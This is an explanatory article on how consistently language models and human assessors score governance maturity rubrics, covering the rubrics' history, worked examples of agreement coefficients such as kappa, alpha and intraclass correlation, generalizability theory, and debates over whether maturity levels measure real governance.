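# How reliably language models score governance maturity, compared with human assessors

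## Maturity rubrics, raters and reliability

A governance maturity rubric is a scoring guide for judging how well an organisation governs some part of its work, such as information security or its use of artificial intelligence (AI). The rubric divides governance into controls, which are individually scored practices or requirements, such as an incident response plan or a rule that a person must approve high-stakes decisions. For each control, the rubric describes the evidence needed for each level on an ordered scale, which usually runs from no practice to a practice that the organisation measures and keeps improving. The assessor is the human who does the scoring. The evidence pack is the set of policies, records and interview statements on which a score is based.

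Auditors, government buyers and compliance departments have relied on maturity ratings since the late 1980s. Language models can now produce these ratings too, taking the rubric and the evidence pack and returning a level with a written reason. Whether that level deserves as much trust as a human assessor's depends on both the model and the rubric.

### One control at six levels

Bhaladhare (2026), in *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis, built a library of 30 controls for organisations that deploy language models, each with a score from 0 to 5. Control 30 is human oversight. It requires that the system itself enforce human approval of high-stakes decisions, and that the organisation keep and review a log of the occasions on which people overrode the system. The thesis spells out all six levels for a different control,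 adversarial testing. Its general definitions, applied to human oversight at a bank whose AI system drafts investment advice, come out roughly like this:

| Level | Evidence that would earn it |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing. Nobody has considered who should check the advice. |
| 1 | A manager says that staff check the advice before it goes out, but has no document to show. |
| 2 | Traces of a one-off effort, such as notes from a review at launch. No formal procedure and no sign of repetition. |
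| 3 | A formal procedure says which advice needs approval and from whom. The system's settings block release without it, and the override log shows that staff follow the procedure. |
| 4 | Everything at level 3, plus figures over time, such as the share of advice that staff reject, which managers review and act on. |
| 5 | Everything at level 4, plus automatic monitoring (an alert when staff approve nearly everything, for instance), trends over several periods and records of the improvements that followed. |

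The maturity level depends on the kind of evidence available. Bhaladhare took the kinds of evidence from a guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which distinguishes three ways of checking a control: interviewing people, examining documents and testing the control itself. Interviews alone support levels 0 and 1, documents support levels 2 and 3, and technical tests and measurements support levels 4 and 5. Two organisations with the same practice can therefore score 1 and 2 because only the second has documented it.

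*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a maturity model for AI agents (programs that take actions on their own), instead keeps the practice and its evidence separate. It scores from 0 to 3 how well a release achieves each of 40 capabilities, and records separately how strong the evidence is, from documentation up to independent testing. Readers can therefore see when a strong safeguard is only documented.

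These scores are ordinal: level 4 is higher than level 3, but the step between them may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2. The boundaries between levels are also imprecise. Bhaladhare, who designed the rubric, set the expected score at "2 to 3" before any scoring began for a control backed by a formal policy with executives' signatures and one documented gap.

### Where the levels come from and who uses them

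Maturity stages predate AI governance by decades. Philip Crosby's 1979 book *Quality is Free* described five stages in an organisation's adoption of quality practices, and engineers at IBM adapted them to software. In 1986, after a request to give the US government a way to assess its software contractors, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began developing the stages into what became the Capability Maturity Model. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) defines the model's five levels as initial, repeatable, defined, managed and optimizing. ISO/IEC 33020, an international standard for process assessment, also uses levels, rating a process on six from incomplete to innovating.

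Recent AI rubrics take their levels from this tradition and most of their content from two 2023 documents. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework groups 72 subcategories of good practice under four functions (govern, map, measure, manage). ISO/IEC 42001 is a certifiable standard for AI management systems. Both state what an organisation should attend to, but Bhaladhare argues that neither gives auditors specific, testable controls, so rubric writers have to supply them. *Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) does so with five levels across 12 domains. The meaning of "maturity" can also change in these rubrics. In *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026), the scale runs from isolated tools to coordinated, autonomous multi-agent systems, so a higher level reflects more capable technology as well as tighter governance.

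Organisations use maturity scores for two purposes. Paulk and colleagues distinguish the software process assessment, in which a company works collaboratively to find its own weaknesses, from the software capability evaluation, in which a buyer audits a bidder and money depends on the outcome. They warn that the two can give different results for the same company, and that even the same method can do so when repeated, because the team may look at a different division or sample of projects. Two assessors can therefore disagree because they examined different parts of a company's work.

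The best-known official use of maturity rubrics today is in US federal information security. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), each agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, rates the agency's security programme every year. CISA's *FY 2025 IG FISMA Metrics Evaluation Guide* (2025) lists the five levels: ad hoc, defined, consistently implemented, managed and measurable, and optimized. The White House budget office regards level 4 or above as effective. In 2026 inspectors had 20 core and 5 supplemental metrics to rate, and Treasury OIG used them to judge one small agency's programme effective in its *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026).

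### From evidence to an overall level

A conventional assessment begins when the organisation's staff fill in a questionnaire. In the procedure that Paulk and colleagues describe, a trained team tallies the answers to find the areas that need a closer look, then visits the site, interviews staff and reads documents. It lists strengths and weaknesses and draws up a profile of the areas where the organisation has met the model's goals. The team uses professional judgement at each step, and must write down its reasons when the organisation's practice clearly differs from the model's. Users too often mistook the early questionnaire for the whole model.

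Assessors usually combine control scores either by averaging them or by applying a staged rule. Bhaladhare takes the mean of the five controls in each of six domains, then expresses the total as a percentage of the maximum. Under a staged rule, such as the one in the Capability Maturity Model, an organisation reaches a level only if it passes every control required for that level. Level 2 of that model comprises six areas, including project planning, quality assurance and configuration management (keeping track of versions and changes), and an organisation that satisfies only five of them remains at level 1.

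The choice between averaging and a staged rule can matter more than any single score. In Bhaladhare's most mature test case, a fictional bank, the model gave 24 of the 30 controls a 4, one a 5, one a 3 and four a 1. The average is 3.6 out of 5, but a strict staged rule covering all thirty controls would put the bank at level 1 because of the four controls scored 1. A one-level scoring mistake on one control shifts the thirty-control average by a thirtieth of a level, but under a staged rule it can move the organisation up or down a whole level, or have no effect.

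Several schemes mix the two. HUD OIG, the inspector general of the US housing department, reported a score of 3.13 on the core metrics for fiscal 2025 alongside an overall rating of level 3. EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) instead counted the metrics on which the environment agency reached level 4, which were 19 of 25. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, object that averages let strength in one part of AI governance hide weakness in another, and their own index gives the weakest of four layers most of the weight. Naik and colleagues compute a weighted score and then apply gates, minimum requirements that can hold a release below the level its score would earn. When they applied the model to 30 public code repositories, the gates determined the levels, rather than the weights.

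### How a model produces a score

Bhaladhare's tool makes one call per control to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small 2025 model from Anthropic. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert compliance auditor and gives it the AI system's name and type, the control's objective, the kinds of evidence to expect, the audit question and a one-line definition of each level from 0 to 5. The model also receives the organisation's written answer and files. It must return a whole number from 0 to 5, a rationale of two or three sentences, one strength, one gap and one recommendation. Ordinary code then averages the scores. An assessor sees the result and can overrule it, though in the thesis's 90 scorings the operator did so only twice, both times because of a file-reading fault.

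The model scored human oversight at the fictional bank 5. It credited technically enforced approval, a check for rubber-stamping and a seven-year audit log, and identified the missing raw override logs as the gap. Those logs are among the evidence listed for the control, so a stricter assessor could reasonably have given a lower score.

A score depends heavily on how the tool prepares files for the model. The tool cuts most text files off at 8,000 characters, a few pages, so a policy's key clause can fall outside the text the model receives. An early version sent Word documents as raw binary data, and every control that depended on one scored too low until Bhaladhare fixed the problem. A human assessor would have noticed an unreadable file and asked for another copy.

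### Four questions about a score

"Reliable" can mean several things here, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence of another.

Repeatability is how consistently one rater gives the same score to the same evidence. It is a concern with language models because they usually generate text with some randomness and can react to small changes in a prompt. Bhaladhare gave identical evidence to Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o several times and chose Haiku because its scores varied less. This does not show that Haiku was more accurate.

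Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which independent raters give the same evidence the same scores. In *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (2026), three models scored the same 34 files of governance instructions for AI tools. Gemini's average was 3.68, Claude's 2.51 and Codex's 2.24. A consistent difference like this is called severity bias, and each model could show it even if it gave the same scores every time. The researchers did not design the panel as a formal reliability study, so the gap is better treated as a warning that models may disagree than as a measurement of how much they do.

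Language models can share a bias, so their agreement with each other doesn't show that they agree with human assessors. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five 2025 models with human experts on cybersecurity risk ratings, and the models' ratings averaged 1.66 lower. Rating a risk is a different task from scoring a control's maturity, so the gap may not be the same size, but models could still share a bias when scoring maturity.

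A maturity score is valid if it reflects real governance. The main worry, which Bhaladhare raises, is that a score may instead reward skill in presenting evidence. The fictional bank's control on protecting the system's hidden instructions got a 1 because the operator mentioned test reports but did not upload them. Another control lost marks because the bank described its architecture in words and supplied no diagram. A human might well have given the same scores on the evidence submitted, and the two raters would then have agreed about the paperwork without capturing the state of the bank's controls. Outside evidence that higher maturity levels go with better outcomes is missing. Acharya's evidence, for example, comes from 750 runs of a simulation.

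Reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. If a model gives the same evidence pack a 2 on Monday and a 4 on Tuesday, at most one of those scores can be right, and a regulator who sees only one cannot tell whether it is. In measurement theory, if random error is the only thing separating scores from the truth, a score's correlation with the truth is the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.5 caps that correlation at about 0.71. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, illustrates consistent error with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Similarly, a model that gave every organisation a 3 would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Scoring the same pack ten times and averaging reduces random error but not a steady bias.

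There is little direct evidence on how reliably language models score governance maturity. Bhaladhare's thesis comes closest, comparing 90 control scores with those of two human assessors, but all three organisations are invented. Naik and colleagues tested how far model judges reproduce their own levels on code repositories, not organisations, and note that agreement among models does not replace agreement with people. After a search that logged 1,659 publications and other records, they also report that none of the maturity, readiness and governance models for agents they examined gives agreement figures for its levels.

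Most other evidence therefore comes from field trials of human assessors, tests of models on legal compliance questions, and experiments with models as graders in other subjects. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a model and an expert judged whether three robot-control models met a list of industrial criteria. Across 447 judgements, they agreed well beyond chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.744, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But each judgement was a yes or a no, and the study did not test whether a model can choose between neighbouring levels, often from incomplete files, as a maturity rubric requires.

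## How agreement on ordinal scores is calculated

Two raters scoring maturity from 0 to 5 can differ by one to five levels, whereas on a yes-or-no judgement they can only agree or disagree. One rater can also score consistently higher than the other. Coefficients of agreement differ in how they account for these differences, so two coefficients can lead to opposite conclusions about the same scores.

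Two invented cases show how much measures of agreement can differ on the same scores. In the generous-model case, an assessor scores 40 controls, ten at each level from 1 to 4, and a model scores every control one level higher. In the crowded case, two raters both give level 2 to 90 of 100 controls. On the other ten, one rater gives a 2 and the other a 3, with each rater giving the 3 five times.

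| Coefficient | What it measures | Generous model | Crowded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Share of controls with identical scores | 0% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | Exact agreement beyond chance | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | Closeness of scores beyond chance | 0.71 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (ordinal) | Closeness beyond chance, for any number of raters | 0.70 | −0.05 |
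| Gwet's AC1 | Exact agreement, with a different allowance for chance | −0.19 | 0.90 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | Whether raters space the controls alike, ignoring a constant gap | 1.00 | −0.05 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | Whether raters give the same numbers | 0.72 | −0.05 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | Whether raters put the controls in the same order | 1.00 | −0.05 |

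### Exact agreement and Cohen's kappa

Exact agreement, also known as percentage agreement, is the number of controls with identical scores divided by the number of controls. It is easy to understand, but raters who use only a few levels will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, takes the luck out:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa is (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is the observed share of identical scores and C is the share expected if each rater kept the same mix of levels but assigned them without looking at the evidence. C is calculated by multiplying the two raters' shares at each level and adding the products. In the generous-model case, the assessor puts a quarter of the controls at each level from 1 to 4, and the model puts a quarter at each level from 2 to 5. They overlap at three levels, so C is 3 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.1875. They never give the same control the same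 score, so A is 0 and kappa is −0.1875 / 0.8125, or −0.23. A negative value means that the raters match less often than expected by chance.

Kappa is often far below percentage agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 models pick the better of two chatbot answers and compared their choices with those of human experts. On one widely used benchmark, models that agreed with the experts about 85% of the time had a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement explains only part of that gap, because the percentage left out comparisons that the experts judged a tie.

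### Why rank correlation can mislead

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each rater's scores with their ranks and measures how closely the two sets of ranks match. The generous model's scores rank in the same order as the assessor's, so the correlation is 1.0 even though the two never give the same score.

*Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies* (El Emam, 1998) distinguishes agreement from association. Two raters agree when they choose the same category. Their ratings are associated when you can predict one rater's category from the other's, even if they never choose the same one. Suppose a model scores every organisation one level higher than the assessor does. A buyer could still use the model's scores to rank bidders, because the order would be the same, but a regulator who requires level 3 would pass organisations that the assessor had put at level 2.

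Correlations are nevertheless common in this field. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists Pearson's and Spearman's among the usual measures for model graders. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark in which models grade answers to German legal problems, also reports the average size of the model's errors, because a model that is stricter or more lenient than human graders by a constant amount can correlate highly with them even when its scores are far from theirs.

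The choice of coefficient matters less when raters have similar averages. In *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021) simulated pairs of raters who agreed closely but whose averages differed by half a standard deviation. Pearson's correlation and quadratically weighted kappa were within 0.10 of each other in 92% of 10,000 runs. The generous model's gap is larger, about 0.9 standard deviations, so comparing the two averages is a sensible first check.

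### Weighted kappa

Plain kappa counts a 1 against a 2 as heavily as a 1 against a 5. Cohen's 1968 extension, weighted kappa, makes the penalty depend on the distance:

weighted kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Linear weights penalise a disagreement by the number of levels between the scores, and quadratic weights by the square of that number. In the generous-model case, the two scores for every control are one level apart, so the observed disagreement is 1 under both. The disagreement expected by chance is the average over all 16 pairings of the assessor's four levels with the model's four. The average squared gap is 3.5, which makes quadratically weighted kappa 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71. The average unsquared gap is 1.5, which makes linearly weighted kappa 1 − 1/1.5, or 0.33. Unweighted kappa for the same forty controls is −0.23, and all three figures are correct.

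Real ratings show the same pattern on a smaller scale. When two observers scored a teacher on 35 items with four levels each, de Raadt and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.61 without weights, 0.68 with linear weights and 0.77 with quadratic weights. They also report that some psychometricians advise against weighted kappa because the choice of weights is arbitrary and results with different weights aren't comparable. But leaving out the weights is also a choice, since it counts a near miss as complete disagreement. Neighbouring levels on a maturity rubric are easy to confuse, so weighting by distance seems reasonable as long as the study states its weights.

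Quadratically weighted kappa has a weakness that the definition hides. In the form that de Raadt and colleagues give, leaving aside a small correction for sample size, it equals

2 × covariance / (variance of rater 1 + variance of rater 2 + squared gap between their averages)

For the generous model that is 2.5 / (1.25 + 1.25 + 1), again 0.71. Severity bias affects only the last term of the denominator, so it has little effect when the scores are widely spread. Suppose the assessor had used only levels 2 and 3, for twenty controls each, and the model had again scored one level higher throughout. The variances would fall to 0.25 each and the coefficient to 0.33, although the model's error would be the same. A study that mixes strong organisations with weak ones will therefore get a higher coefficient than a study of similar organisations, even if the model is equally wrong in both.

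### More than two raters

Krippendorff's alpha covers any number of raters and tolerates missing scores. Its general form is

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do, the observed disagreement, is the average squared distance between each pair of scores that different raters gave the same control. De is the same average over all pairs of scores, whichever control they belong to. A control with only one score is excluded because there is nothing to compare it with.

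For ordinal scores, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, measures the distance between two levels by counting all the scores at the levels in between, plus half the scores at each of the two levels. The generous-model case has 80 scores: ten 1s, twenty each of 2, 3 and 4, and ten 5s. The distance from 1 to 2 is 5 + 10 = 15, and from 2 to 3 it is 10 + 10 = 20. The formula doesn't assume that the levels are evenly spaced, but a step between two common levels, such as 2 and 3 here, counts for more than a step at either end of the scale.

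The choice of distance between ratings also changes alpha. In an example from Krippendorff, four observers rate 12 items, with 7 of the 48 possible ratings missing. Alpha is 0.74 when the ratings are treated as unordered categories, 0.82 as ordinal and 0.85 as equally spaced.

The intraclass correlation comes from the analysis of variance, a method that divides the spread in a set of numbers among its sources. It is the share of that spread which comes from real differences between controls. There are several versions, two of which matter most here:

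consistency = control variance / (control variance + error variance)

absolute agreement = control variance / (control variance + rater variance + error variance)

The rater variance is the spread between the raters' averages, which is their severity bias. For the generous model, the control variance is 1.28, the rater variance is 0.5 and the error variance is zero, so consistency is 1.0 and absolute agreement is 0.72. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both figures, along with an older version that doesn't separate rater variance from error variance, because a consistency figure above the absolute-agreement figure is a sign of systematic bias. If a paper reports "the ICC" without naming the version, readers can't tell whether differences in severity counted as disagreement.

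### Crowded scores and the kappa paradoxes

Maturity scores often bunch at one level, as they did at Bhaladhare's fictional bank. Bunching produces the odd results in the crowded case. Each rater there scores 95 controls at level 2 and five at level 3, so C is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or −0.05. If the raters had agreed on 45 twos and 45 threes and disagreed on the other ten in the same way, exact agreement would still be 90%, but C would be 0.5 and kappa 0.80.

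*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes two paradoxes of kappa. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when both raters use one category far more than the other, and it can rise when raters differ about how common each category is. Suppose two raters give each of 100 controls a 2 or a 3 and agree on 60. Kappa is 0.13 if one rater gives sixty 3s and the other seventy, but 0.26 if one gives sixty and the other thirty. The larger difference in severity lowers the agreement expected by chance, which raises kappa.

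When both raters give every control the same single level, kappa is undefined because its formula becomes zero divided by zero. El Emam had to exclude four of 75 software processes from a study of assessors for this reason. Park and Jung (2003), in *Evaluating interrater agreement with intraclass correlation coefficient in SPICE-based software process assessment*, tried the intraclass correlation on assessments where kappa had failed, and it worked for some of them. It can't work for all of them, because it measures a share of the variance, which is undefined when the ratings don't vary.

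Kilem Gwet argues that the fault lies in kappa's estimate of luck. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, starts from the idea that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that raters who put nearly everything in one category are probably not guessing much. The AC1 coefficient keeps the form of kappa but replaces C with

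C = sum of p(1 − p) over all levels / (q − 1)

Here p is the average share of scores at a level and q is the number of levels. On a scale from 0 to 5, the crowded case gives C = 0.095 / 5, or 0.019, and AC1 = 0.90. Gwet also simulated two raters looking for a trait that 95% of people had, with each rater guessing 5% of the time. Kappa was 32% to 39% below the true reliability, while AC1 was within 1% of it.

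That simulation assumes that a rater who isn't guessing is right, but an assessor can be quite sure of a maturity level and still be wrong. AC1 can also be high for raters who learn nothing from the evidence. If two raters never open the files and each give a 2 to a random 95% of controls and a 3 to the rest, they will agree on about 90.5% of controls. Their AC1 will be 0.90, the same as in the crowded case, while their kappa will be about zero. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, argue against criticizing researchers for still using kappa, and the crowded case gives them some support. The two raters there put ten controls at level 3 between them but agreed on none of those ten, a failure that shows up in kappa but not in AC1.

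When scores cluster at a few levels, a study should print the full table of paired levels, along with exact agreement and a chance-corrected coefficient. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to kappa and alpha because one dominant label can push both coefficients down even when the models often match. The study should also state that its sample had almost no variation. If nearly all of a hundred controls deserve a 2, the results can't show whether the raters would tell a 1 from a 4. To test that, the study should add evidence packs of clearly different quality and score again.

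### What counts as a good kappa

Most papers describe kappa values in words using the scale in Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. A value below zero is "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". They offered these labels for discussing one example and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary".

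In that example, one neurologist in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans sorted patient records into four ordered classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 64 of 149 Winnipeg patients. The Winnipeg neurologist put 84 patients in the "certain" class, and the New Orleans neurologist put 44 there. Unweighted kappa is 0.21, which is "fair", but kappa with quadratic weights is 0.52, which is "moderate", so changing the weights alone can raise the label.

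Authors also label the same kappa value differently. Joseph Fleiss's scale has "poor" below 0.40, "intermediate to good" up to 0.75 and "excellent" above that, so a kappa of 0.30 is "poor" on his scale but "fair" on another. A teaching page from the University of York, *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, notes that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the ratings. El Emam thought that labels from medicine might not suit software assessments, and built a separate benchmark from assessors' field results.

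Labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" are even less reliable when the sample is small. If two raters agree on 28 of 40 controls and chance agreement is 25%, kappa is 0.60, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.79. That range covers all of "moderate" and nearly all of "substantial".

### Splitting the variance

A single coefficient doesn't show where disagreement comes from. A low figure could mean that one rater is harsh, that the raters favour different organisations, or that a model's scores wobble from run to run, and each of these needs a different fix. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates the size of each source. It treats a score as an overall average plus separate contributions, each with its own variance. For maturity scores the main ones are:

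| Source of variance | What it means |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Real differences between organisations, which the assessment is meant to detect |
| Control | Some controls are harder to satisfy than others |
| Rater | Severity bias |
| Organisation × rater | A rater is harsher on some organisations than on others |
| Organisation × control × rater | Raters disagree about particular controls at particular organisations |
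| Run | The same rater gives the same evidence a different score next time |

In a G-study, several raters each score every control at several organisations more than once, and a statistical model estimates how much each source, such as differences between raters or between runs, contributes to the variance in scores. A D-study then uses these estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with more raters or more runs.

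Suppose an organisation's result is its average over a fixed set of N controls, scored by R raters with K runs each. The error that could change the order of organisations is

relative error = (organisation × rater) / R + (organisation × control × rater) / (N × R) + run / (N × R × K)

The error that matters when comparing an organisation with a fixed level is larger:

absolute error = relative error + rater / R + (control × rater) / (N × R)

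Reliability is the variance of real differences between organisations, divided by that variance plus the error variance. Using relative error gives the generalizability coefficient, which suits ranking organisations, and using absolute error gives the dependability coefficient, which suits checking them against a required level. Run-to-run noise is divided by the numbers of controls, raters and runs, so it is often already small in an average over thirty controls, whereas severity bias shrinks only with more raters.

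*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated scores for 120 emails in which language learners ask a professor for more time. Three models scored each email five times with each of four wordings of the same rubric. With one model and one wording, repeated runs agreed closely (alpha between 0.91 and 0.94). For scores meant to hold across any reasonable model and wording, a single score had a generalizability coefficient of only 0.74 and a dependability coefficient of 0.67. Using five runs instead of one raised the generalizability coefficient to 0.78, while four calls spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88. The largest source of error was that the models ranked the emails differently, which repeated runs of one model can't reduce.

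Kishore chose the variances to illustrate the method, so the numbers don't describe any actual model. Studies of real scoring systems show a similar pattern, though. In the applications covered by *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the choice of model most often accounted for the bulk of the variance, while repeat runs and temperature (the setting that controls randomness) mattered much less. Governance studies could copy the design of *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025). Two human and seven AI raters scored writing by the same 30 people, and the researchers estimated the variances separately for humans and for AI.

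The method treats the steps between levels as equal. Stanford AIMS Lab describes an alternative that assumes a hidden continuous quality, which each rater divides into levels at their own thresholds. A rater reluctant to award a 5 has a higher top threshold. The method's estimates are also imprecise when there are few raters. With three models, Kishore's estimate of the variance in severity was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.1.

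The method can't detect a bias that all the raters share. Kishore gave the simulated models a preference for longer emails, which added 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. Neither the reliability figures nor the usual checks of agreement with human raters revealed it. It showed up only when Kishore plotted the gap between model and human scores against length. A governance study could plot the same gap against the length of the policies in an evidence pack.

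### What a study should report

A study that compares a model with assessors should publish these figures, all from the same evidence packs:

- The full table of paired levels, showing how often the assessor gave a 2 and the model a 3, and so on. Readers can calculate most of the other coefficients from it.
- Exact agreement, and the share of controls on which the two were within one level.
- The average gap between model and assessor with its sign, which shows severity bias, and the average gap without its sign, which shows the typical size of an error.
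- Quadratically weighted kappa for two raters, or ordinal alpha for more, with the weights or distance named and a 95% interval. Controls at one organisation share an evidence pack, so the interval should treat organisations as the sample. Ninety scores from three organisations are closer to three observations than to ninety.
- The same figures for assessors against each other. *BenGER* measures how reliable one human grader is, and how reliable the graders' average is, and reads the model's agreement against those limits. A model can't be expected to match one assessor much better than a second assessor would.
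- Agreement on pass or fail, if the scores feed such a decision, along with the rate of wrong results at the pass mark. *BenGER* reports a separate kappa for this because a high correlation doesn't guarantee agreement at the threshold.
- The variance due to organisation, control, rater and run, with more than one model and more than one wording of the prompt. If the study used a single model and prompt, its reliability figures apply to that combination only.

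## Whether maturity levels measure governance

Agreement coefficients compare raters with one another, so they can't show whether an organisation at level 4 is better governed than one at level 2, which is what a buyer or a regulator wants to know. *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* (El Emam and Goldenson, 1999) points out that a higher level indicates better governance only if the practices in the rubric improve results and the score reflects how far the organisation follows them.

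Researchers have studied the Capability Maturity Model and ISO/IEC 15504, the predecessor of ISO/IEC 33020, for far longer than they have studied any AI rubric, so most of the evidence is about software development.

### The dispute over the Capability Maturity Model

In the US government's early capability evaluations, auditors turned the answers to 85 yes-or-no questions into a maturity level. Bollinger and McGowan objected in *A critical look at software capability evaluations* (1991) that the grading was unfair and rested on too narrow a basis. Watts Humphrey, who had devised the maturity framework, and Bill Curtis, a co-author of the model, replied in *Comments on 'a critical look'* (1991) that the article had a serious flaw. They pointed out that the Software Engineering Institute had instructed its auditors on how to treat grades when awarding contracts. Curtis later explained that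 evaluators learned to compare bidders' risks using a profile of strengths and weaknesses instead of scoring maturity levels.

This reply defends the evaluations by no longer defending the maturity level they assign. *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations* (Bollinger and McGowan, 2009) still called the 85 answers an "astonishingly sparse data set" for a label that could bar a company from federal contracts. A regulator who receives only an overall AI governance level is in the same position as the buyer Bollinger and McGowan were worried about.

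*The Immaturity of CMM* (Bach, 1994) argues that the model has no formal theory behind it, only the experience of knowledgeable people, and that other knowledgeable people could write a different, equally credible model. James Bach, a process specialist who had worked at the software company Borland, added that the model's success stories might show only that companies improve when people work together on anything. He also noted that Microsoft, Apple and Borland were succeeding, though he reckoned all of them would have been at level 1.

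Curtis, in *A Mature View of the CMM*, answered that more than 500 software professionals reviewed each version of the model. Curtis also argued that the model did have a theory, borrowed from quality management, that nobody can improve a process they can't repeat, and noted that Bach had not studied the model's detailed practices. But expert review can only establish what El Emam and Goldenson call content validity, meaning that the rubric covers what experts think is important. It doesn't show that organisations do better as they reach higher maturity levels.

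Bach's counterexamples don't settle the matter either, because a few firms can succeed at level 1 even if higher levels go with better results on average. But they count against treating a low level as proof of bad work. Bollinger and McGowan's 2009 article describes the model's successor, CMMI, as a set of necessary but not sufficient constraints for truly important software systems, which leaves room for a consumer software firm to do well without them.

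### One ladder or several

An earlier theory that organisations mature in stages had already done badly when tested. In 1973 Richard Nolan derived four stages of corporate computing from the budgets of three firms, and textbooks adopted them. El Emam and Goldenson quote a review which concluded that most of the theory's testable predictions had failed. The signs of maturity didn't reliably rise together, and sometimes moved in opposite directions.

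Researchers tested the order of levels in the forerunner of the Capability Maturity Model by checking whether organisations that had passed a level answered yes to the questions belonging to it. They concluded that the order seemed "arbitrary" and was "unsupported". When they derived an order from the answers instead, code and design reviews came at the bottom, although the official scheme had put them at level 3. The sample wasn't limited to successful organisations, so the new order isn't necessarily a better one to follow. A later, unpublished study found that organisations did follow the order in ISO/IEC 15504, but they were taking part in trials of that standard, and their assessors knew the expected sequence.

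Curtis defends the ladder by arguing that it only sets priorities and that no rule forbids taking practices out of order. Peer review of code is valuable at any stage, for example, but teams drop it when a schedule becomes absurd, so it makes sense to control schedules first. This is reasonable advice for a company planning improvements but a poor basis for a staged score, because an organisation with good reasons for adopting practices in a different order will score lower than its practices deserve.

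Studies of the scores also suggest that maturity is more than one quality, although a single level represents it as one. Curtis surveyed staff at three organisations about the model's goals and found that their answers fell into seven clusters, several of which cut across the model's own areas. Clark's thesis found three clusters with different contents in data from 50 organisations. El Emam (1998), in *The Internal Consistency of the ISO/IEC 15504 Software Process Capability Scale*, analysed ratings of 332 processes at 23 organisations and found two clear dimensions. One covered levels 1 to 3, which concern whether people carry out, plan and define the process. The other covered levels 4 and 5, which concern measurement and continuous improvement.

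Combining these dimensions into one level can hide a lot of information. Under the aggregation rule in *An Empirical Evaluation of the ISO/IEC 15504 Assessment Model* (El Emam and Jung, 2000), a process stays at level 1 if it only partially achieves planning and tracking, even if it fully achieves every other attribute. El Emam and Jung surveyed the lead assessors of 57 assessments, who found the model useful but doubted that their ratings were consistent, especially at levels 4 and 5.

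AI researchers have made the same criticism of their own work. In 2025, Jan Bosch and Helena Holmström Olsson published a five-level model of AI adoption in software engineering. After 18 interviews with senior practitioners, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues concluded in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) that a single scale hides more than it shows. One interviewee worked on driver assistance systems with a target of one failure in 100 million hours, and another worked at a government ministry where 94% of staff used generative AI every day while officials were still writing the policies.

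Bosch and colleagues replace the single scale with eight dimensions, including the scope of the AI's authority, human oversight and traceability. They argue that higher levels aren't inherently better, because safeguards should match the authority that the organisation gives to the AI. Too few safeguards create risk, and too many create needless friction. On this view, a firm that uses AI only to draft internal memos could be well governed at level 2, and a hospital that lets AI adjust drug doses could be badly governed at level 3. The argument is plausible, but Bosch and colleagues present it as a hypothesis for others to test. Each dimension also has five ordered levels, so a rater has to choose between neighbouring levels eight times instead of once.

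### Documents and the size of the organisation

Bach warned that companies told to formalise their work often end up with two processes, a simplified public one and a richer one that staff practise in private. Companies also develop what Bach called "level envy" and pursue the rating instead of the improvement. Curtis largely agreed about the danger. Executives were announcing slogans such as "Level 5 by 1995!", which gave everyone an interest in passing and turned the assessment into an audit with canned answers.

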